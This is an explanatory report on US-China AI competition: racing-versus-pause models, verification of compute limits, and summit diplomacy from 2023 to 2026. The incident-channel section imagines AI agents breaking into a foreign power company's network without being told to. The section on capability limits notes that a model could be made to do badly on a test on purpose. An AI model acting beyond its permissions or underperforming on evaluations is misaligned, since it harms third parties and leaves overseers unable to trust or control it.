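Roussel and colleagues point out that the temptation to race is greatest when rivals are nearly level and falls as the winner's advantage shrinks. They support both points with a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager of how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects safety.

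Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But pausing carries no risk in the model, so the 15% has to be the extra risk from racing, whereas the surveys covered the danger from AI in general. The figure matters a great deal because if racing brought the same gain in speed at a 5% risk, two level states would be in a prisoner's dilemma until the cost reached 6.8 instead of 1.59.

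"Pause" also has an unusual meaning here. It means a delay that lasts until someone has solved the safety problem, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and does so without risk. A pause that never ended, or that ended with the problem unsolved, would be worth less than 0.5.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters, opinion polls and official measures such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump later revoked. Dung is one of the seven co-authors, and two others work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, so this isn't fully independent support for the earlier paper.

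### When rivals can see and respond

In the games described so far, each state chooses once, but real developers can speed up or slow down when they see what a rival is doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this for two companies that care only about profit, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances steadily at a speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk λ per unit of time of a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, a company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. In the simplest case, where λ is the same however far AI has run ahead, there are three possibilities:

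- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain restraint, and racing is stable.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research, and either is stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety research is stable and an all-out race is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both companies would get if both raced. If the risk is smaller than that, even two companies that trusted each other completely would prefer to race. The upper limit is higher because a company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival.

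With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Companies then give up much less growth by waiting for safety, so they can sustain restraint at a fifth of the risk. This is useful to governments because they can fund safety research without anyone else's agreement.

In the middle range, each company can restrain the other by threatening to race permanently if it sees the other speed up. Until then, both keep pace with safety research. The threat works less well if progress stays hidden until a company releases a model. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development and new work takes six months to become public. A company that cheats then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival can react. If the delay is too long, the threat no longer prevents a race.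 Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in letting outside evaluators track unreleased AI.

Visibility could make teams more reckless in the 2013 model, but those teams chose their level of safety once and could not punish a rival for speeding up. Visibility is more likely to help when rivals can respond to what they see.

Restraint may also fail if stopping is permanent. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, companies facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

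In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company's profits and survival don't depend on reaching a finish line. A lead makes a company richer but never lets it eliminate its rival. The model therefore leaves out what states say they fear most, which is that a rival could use its lead to eliminate them.

### Whether anyone could win outright

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the power a country gains from AI may depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is, whereas supporters of racing tend to imagine a level of AI that gives its owner power over everyone below it. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lead that large would be hard to open up, because a follower could sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model. Keeping the most capable states from stealing a model takes level five on a five-level scale of computer security, and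 AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.

AI that rapidly improved itself could still give one state a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. That is a reason to fear a large lead, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence only if its owner could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. He considers both unlikely.

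A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The target could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Defence would be even harder, because even if a shield stopped every missile, a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear devices or send them by sea.

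Economic growth wouldn't solve the problem either. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but no one can safely invade it. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more nuclear risk.

He accepts that AGI could matter militarily. For instance, better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan, and a state that could disable a rival's command systems might have a large advantage for a while. But he worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

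Fearon's argument is strongest against the claim that AGI would let the United States or China conquer the other. It is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, which the winner might still coerce. It also depends on the target having time to adapt, so a very sudden jump in capability would weaken it. He admits that his argument doesn't cover every imaginable power, such as the ability to control the minds of a country's leaders.

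The results of the model by Roussel and colleagues depend heavily on the size of the winner's advantage. For the two evenly matched states, cutting that advantage from 1 to 0.5 lowers the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.29. If the advantage is below about 0.39, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that pauses, even if losing control would do no harm. Someone who accepts Fearon's argument can therefore reject racing without believing that AI is especially likely to escape control.

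### What leaders believe about the prize

But governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same Perry World House and RAND collection that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than when it arrives or what it can actually do. A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable may attack first, using missiles, sabotage, cyberattacks or assassination. The collection's editors add that fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack first even if such a strike were not technically feasible.

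Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack: protecting AI facilities, threatening to retaliate and reassuring the rival. Protection and reassurance can conflict, because a state might reassure its rival by leaving its data centres open to attack. He also notes that China might not want to attack if it is content to be a fast follower.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the great powers prevent a race by threatening to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, so that nobody tries to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they doubt that it would be stable. The plan works only if every government believes in both the danger and the threat. If AI companies became good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile strike. A government might also be wrong about what was happening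 inside a data centre.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, draws the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states are unsure how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. A shorter period would leave less time for miscalculation. AGI could then make crises safer by helping leaders predict how a rival would interpret moves such as a blockade or a round of sanctions.

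Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can roughly judge how capable their rivals' AI is from published tests and the amount of compute in use. She concedes that a state that reveals its capabilities while its rival hides theirs could be worse off, and that this is another prisoner's dilemma. Competition makes hiding more attractive, so a faster race may well be less open. Fudenberg and Koh's results support her case for openness, but in their model openness helps rivals slow down.

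Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to the other half of the argument. He reports in the same collection that outside testers used to have months to test some new models, but by 2025 often had days or weeks. He attributes the change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. Even if Kreps is right that uncertainty causes crises, states could reduce it by sharing information while AI development continues at its present pace, without the extra risk of accidents that speeding up would bring.

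### The case for racing

A sensible advocate of racing can accept that superintelligence is very dangerous. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing looks rational. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which American leaders consider as bad as losing control. Going ahead then carries half the risk of disaster.

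Other arguments also favor racing. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and may need them as assistants. A lead may also start to compound. In either game, a government that is almost certain its rival will race should usually race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what, because they argue that no such certainty exists. They add that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

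Katzke and Futerman's example can be used to test that answer. It assumes the United States is sure to finish first. If racing leaves China a chance x of finishing first, the total risk from racing is 0.1 × (1 − x) + x, which is more than 20% when x is above one in nine. The Chinese models released in 2026 were only months behind, so an American government could not easily rule out a chance that high.

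The result changes if the chance that China would build superintelligence whatever the United States did is 80% instead of 20%. The United States should then race unless racing would give China a better than 78% chance of winning. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what China would do if the United States held back. Some of China's leading companies say they want superintelligence, but the public evidence about its government doesn't support a figure anywhere near 80%.

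## 2023 to 2026: what an agreement to limit frontier AI would have to contain

An agreement could let the United States and China each check whether the other was holding back. It would need a limit that inspectors can measure, a reliable way to measure it, and a way to respond to cheating. Researchers have worked on all three in some detail, but much of the equipment has been proposed but not built.

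### What to limit

An agreement could limit the compute used to train an AI system, the system's capabilities, or how people use it.

Compute is the easiest input to measure because chips are physical objects, while algorithms can be sent by email. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would set a maximum number of arithmetic operations for training. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips.

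A fixed cap loses its effect as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, after three years the permitted amount would achieve what had once taken eight times as much. The draft also restricts dangerous AI research, which would help, but research is much harder to check than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers letting chips run existing models while forbidding large training runs. But a model able to do AI research could carry out forbidden work on chips that were only running existing models, so inspectors would have to know what people were asking it to do.

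In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China limit AI capability. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029 to prevent AI from improving itself at runaway speed. Progress continues until AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then pauses until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

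A limit on capability would target the danger more directly than a limit on compute, but nobody can count capability, and a developer could deliberately have its model do badly on a test. To address this, Plan A proposes that companies publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres, while keeping conversations with customers private. This would also let other companies and countries catch up, which Plan A supports as a way to avoid a monopoly. It would be a major concession by the United States, which would give up most of its lead.

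### Finding the chips

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). That makes new chips fairly easy to track from the factory. Most of them also end up in a few places. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

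A government could check many of these declarations from outside, since large data centres and their power supplies are visible by satellite. Inspectors could then count the chips inside. Governments could also check roughly where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km of cable away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rough version already works on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026 a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

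Older chips are harder to trace, especially those smuggled into China. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI if chips keep spreading to many small owners. It suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and renting them computing power over the internet instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centers.

Kokotajlo argues that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is reassuring while the open projects are advancing, but during a pause a secret project would only have to pass a frontier that had stopped advancing. Plan A's team had different intuitions about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that substantial uncertainty remains.

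### Checking what the chips do

A count of chips doesn't show whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. The most thorough study of this problem is *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres and that armed forces will use AI for secret work. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

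Their scheme tries to prove that a data centre followed the rules without showing anyone its secrets:

1. As the data centre works, it produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings tied to its code and data. The strings reveal nothing, but they will no longer match if anyone changes the data afterwards.
2. The owner sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together and that neither can look inside.
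3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and run the other country's tests on them.
4. Only the verdict comes out.

Some leading AI chips can already produce such commitments using confidential computing, which lets others confirm what a chip ran without seeing the data. The alternative is to put recording devices on the network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one that would sit on the link between a data centre and the outside world.

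Engineers may also be able to make data centres bad at training. Kokotajlo wants them to develop kits that restrict existing data centres to running finished models. Racks of chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous updates, while a rack that serves customers mostly sends text. If a rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day. Developers can exchange smaller updates less often, so a limit like this would slow training without making it impossible.

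### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

A more ambitious idea is to build the rules into the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe a small guarantee processor attached to each AI chip. It could prove what the chip had done and prevent the chip from doing something forbidden.

Neither China nor the United States would be likely to trust such a processor if it came from the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design it together and justify every choice to each other, which would make a back door hard to hide. If they can't work together that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock itself whenever the two gave different results. Each side would then have to trust only its own processor and the casing around both.

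Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching someone who slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, and a 95% chance of catching someone who slipped in 3,000. This would be a good defence against secret training, which takes a very large number of chips, but a poor one against theft, since a single doctored device might be enough to copy a powerful model.

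Harack and colleagues are doubtful about new mechanisms on the chip itself, because these would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Equipment elsewhere in the data centre can use older, simpler chips that both sides can examine, and engineers might build and install it within months. In the long run, the two approaches could be used together, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

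*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts the methods by how ready they are and finds an awkward pattern, in which the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Together with the other work, it gives roughly this picture:

| Method | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection, monitoring of power use, export controls | Usable now |
| Confidential computing | On some leading chips, but uncertain against the most skilled attackers |
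| Location checks | Prototype |
| Recorders on network cables | Design |
| Neutral data centre | Concept |
| Meters and off-switches on chips, proof of what a training run did | Research |

Money is probably not the main obstacle. The 80,000 Hours summary of Plan A estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1% more. Harack and colleagues think the political will to build and install the equipment is missing.

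### What follows a breach

The simplest response to cheating is for the other side to resume developing AI. That threat is enough to deter cheating if the other side would find out in time and could still catch up.

A long slowdown makes this more dangerous, because the world keeps building data centres in the meantime. If the deal broke down after several years, both sides would race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had at the start. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this would matter little if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway. But if the risk without an agreement was 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept AI from improving itself very quickly, the agreement could have removed the main safeguard.

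Plan A deals with this through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia and China would put its own in a country such as Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Chips might also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running. If China caught the United States cheating, it would withhold permission, and the new American chips would stop working. In theory, both countries would then be back where they were before the deal.

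That would let each government shut down much of the other's economy. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 because AI does most of the work, and after several years of rapid building, nearly all of the chips doing it would be new. A false alarm could cause a depression, and a government could threaten a shutdown in a dispute about something else, such as Taiwan. The superpowers lived with similar dangers under nuclear deterrence because they had no defence against missiles, whereas here each would have to give the other this power voluntarily.

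*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects. The plan's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if they do.

### The objection that inspection would expose too much

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think most of this effort is misdirected. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, they argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell which it is. But AI also runs through a country's whole economy and armed forces, so a close examination reveals far more than whether the country is keeping its promise. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Vaynman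 described with Coe.

A technology can have one of these problems and still be controllable. Civilian and military nuclear programmes have a lot in common, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who visited a power station learned little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept inspections. Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because they expect that inspectors of the most capable models would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which no great power would show a rival.

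This argument is very persuasive for AI in weapons, and Harack and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion there. It is less persuasive for a limit on training, because inspectors who count chips in a commercial data centre learn something about a country's industrial strength but very little about how its missiles select targets. Governments can make such inspections easier by keeping AI data centres away from secret military sites. The neutral data centre would also answer the objection directly, since it would release only a verdict. But it would hold the most valuable secrets of two rival powers in one building, and it would have to withstand the best spies of both. Until somebody has built one and tried hard to break into it, Vaynman and Volpe have good reason to doubt that governments would accept inspections that went much beyond counting chips.

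### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military AI recognisable rather than limit AI. They think governments can choose to do this, and they give long-range rockets as an example. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to carry heavier loads. These decisions had nothing to do with arms control, but together they made it easy to tell a missile from a space launcher.

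A small group of leading states and companies would set the standards for AI. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and explain their decisions in a way people can understand. The members would audit one another and sell military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear technology.

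Companies might join for commercial reasons. Timber firms sought certification because buyers paid more for certified wood and big retailers insisted on it. American chemical companies supported US participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are large buyers of AI, so they could put similar pressure on AI companies.

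The scheme has some serious weaknesses. A watermark identifies only the systems whose owners want to obey the rules. A state hiding a weapon would leave it off, and inspectors looking for unmarked weapons would be back in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel could work only if a cheat could not keep its advantage secret for long, gain much from it, or use AGI to eliminate its rivals. The cartel would therefore not work in the situation that most worries people who want a limit on frontier AI. Even if it worked perfectly, its members could build superintelligence as fast as they liked, provided they labelled the military version, though it might still prevent some dangerous misunderstandings about weapons.

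### Why a paused leader has more time than its lead suggests

Both the cartel and a pause depend on how long a country has to respond when its rival cheats. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (F − B)

F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap between them each month, so the follower learns more slowly as the gap narrows.

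Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeping pace. Its own research adds 1 unit of capability a month and diffusion adds 3.9, so both countries advance 4.9 units a month and the gap is about 29 units. If the leader then stops, the follower needs about twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its old speed, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. After six months it is still 9 units behind and gaining only 2.2 a month.

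(This is a simplified version. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up over time, and diffusion provides 81% of its progress at first.)

However, the 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and used them to work out how important diffusion had to be. If less of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the leader has less time. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

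### Why the time runs out

In an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their AI and the gap stays the same. But Gan assumes that they keep building data centres, with compute doubling every six months. The later a follower breaks the agreement, the more chips it has for its own research and the less time it needs to catch up with the leader. It would need 12 months if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months after two years. An observer who looked only at the two countries' models would not see this change.

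To work out when the agreement fails, Gan uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, 1 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. If the chance of being caught is 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from pausing. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being caught is at least 32%.

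With less time to catch a cheat, the countries need more intensive monitoring to keep the chance at 32%, and they have to pay for it:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Once the last figure falls below 1, both countries would rather race than go on paying. That happens at month 18.9.

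The agreement lasts until month 25.5 if it also requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, because a safer pause is worth more to both. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, because a country that cheated could not catch up before the planned three-year pause ended. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. Plan A's pause is supposed to be longer, at five years.

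### How much weight the dates can bear

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control of AI. The cost of monitoring is invented too, and it isn't in dollars, so nobody can compare it with the estimates for Plan A. It also leaves out Vaynman and Volpe's main concern about monitoring, which is what inspectors might learn.

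Other assumptions matter just as much. The model treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the same calibration a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. It also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time shrinks as well, cooperation can end at month 12.4. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart isn't believable.

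The main calibration may also be too generous for the United States and China. It assumes the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, and in Gan's model a country with a quarter of the compute does research half as fast, so a country with a seventh would do research about 38% as fast. For followers six months behind whose research runs at 27% and 42% of the leader's speed, Gan's results are months 8.0 and 2.5. China would fall between them if it used its chips as well as the United States does.

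The mechanism is more robust than the dates, since it requires only that compute keeps growing while AI does not advance. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9, and slower growth would push the date back. Negotiators could therefore gain time by limiting new data centres as well as training. Plan A's kill switches, which Gan's model doesn't include, have a similar purpose. They would remove the compute that a cheating party had gained since the deal began, but only on chips it had declared.

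## 2023 to 2026: summits, US-China talks and calls to slow down

Any such agreement would need the American and Chinese governments to negotiate, and they have talked about AI on and off since 2023. They have agreed that people should control nuclear weapons and that each side should be able to warn the other about serious AI incidents. Neither has accepted any limit on developing AI. In 2026 the leading American AI companies made some of the most prominent calls to slow down, and both governments rejected them.

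### The pause letter and the early summits

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had set up an AI company that same month.

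The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4, so nobody else could have said whether a rival's next model exceeded the letter's limit. The letter was not binding, and no major laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's own schedule.

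Governments and companies then made a series of promises, none of them legally binding:

| Step | Promise | Who took part | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | To study the risks of frontier AI together and keep meeting | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Only whether they met |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None | American and Chinese officials | Nothing |
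| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | To publish safety policies, and not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu | Whether a company had published a policy |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | The two presidents | Nothing |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | To make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Nothing |

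At the Bletchley Park summit in England, China and the United States both acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit's most practical result came on the second day, when a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with the leading companies on testing new models before release.

The Geneva talks grew out of a meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. At the talks, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold another round for 28 months.

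The statement on nuclear weapons was probably the easiest of these promises to make, since neither president wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. It was still useful as reassurance, because a government that suspected its rival of automating its nuclear forces might have felt pressure to automate its own. But nobody outside a country's nuclear command can see whether that country is keeping the promise.

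In Paris the United States refused to sign a text that contained no limits. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text covered national security too thinly. The US refusal removed no real protection, but it made clear that the new administration saw even vague international commitments as a drawback.

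### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July officials were planning a meeting for September, which would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

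People in both countries described the talks partly in terms of the competition. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If that was why the Americans valued the talks, China had a good reason to reveal very little. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

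On the weekend of 19 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said beforehand that he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models, according to Axios. The agenda also included trade and rare earths. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first held within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva meeting was the two countries' first AI dialogue of any kind.

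Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. At the end of his visit, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Their announcements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the term does not appear in the Chinese text.

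This is less significant than it looks, because Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence." The two governments had not opened talks specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

### The incident channel

Some people compared the channel to the telephone hotline of the Cold War. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network without being told to, for example, Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking them. A quick warning over the channel could stop them from retaliating.

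The two governments have published very little about how this would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such details can matter a lot. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

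A government also has reasons not to use the channel. To report an incident, it must admit that it or one of its companies has lost control of something, and it may reveal how. Outsiders can't check whether it has left other incidents unreported.

The channel doesn't slow AI development, and nobody claimed it would. The Cold War hotline didn't limit weapons either. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, nine years before they signed SALT I. The precedent is partly encouraging because it shows that rivals can start by communicating and agree on limits later, but AI can change a great deal in nine years.

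At the September summit, China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, a step that bears on military AI. The Associated Press reported the agreement in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi had called for safeguards, but China's foreign ministry said it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN would give China's many partners a voice but would be slow to settle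 a problem between two countries.

### Shenzhen

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he wanted and expected the next meeting to include an exchange of the two countries' best methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be modest but real cooperation, because better tests help both sides avoid accidents, and a country can share many of them without revealing how it builds its models.

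On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers could rent computing power.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

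The main news about AI came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' account, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him wording the promise in two ways. One is that humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no major military operation begins without a human involved.

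The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of such drones to carry it out. Either country would give up very little by agreeing to the second, because no government is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own.

It is also unclear how firmly China has agreed to either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work. If the agreement is real, it is broader than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons and just as hard to check, since a software update can remove the human from a weapon's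 decisions.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and the military agreement.

### Whether the dialogue has met

The dialogue has met at least once if the New York session on AI in September counts. It is less clear whether the November session took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss the risks of AI, according to Phoenix TV's *US and China to continue discussing AI in Shenzhen* (2026, title translated). On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session.

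There was no public sign of a separate session by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough. Either would be a weak start for a dialogue that was supposed to become regular.

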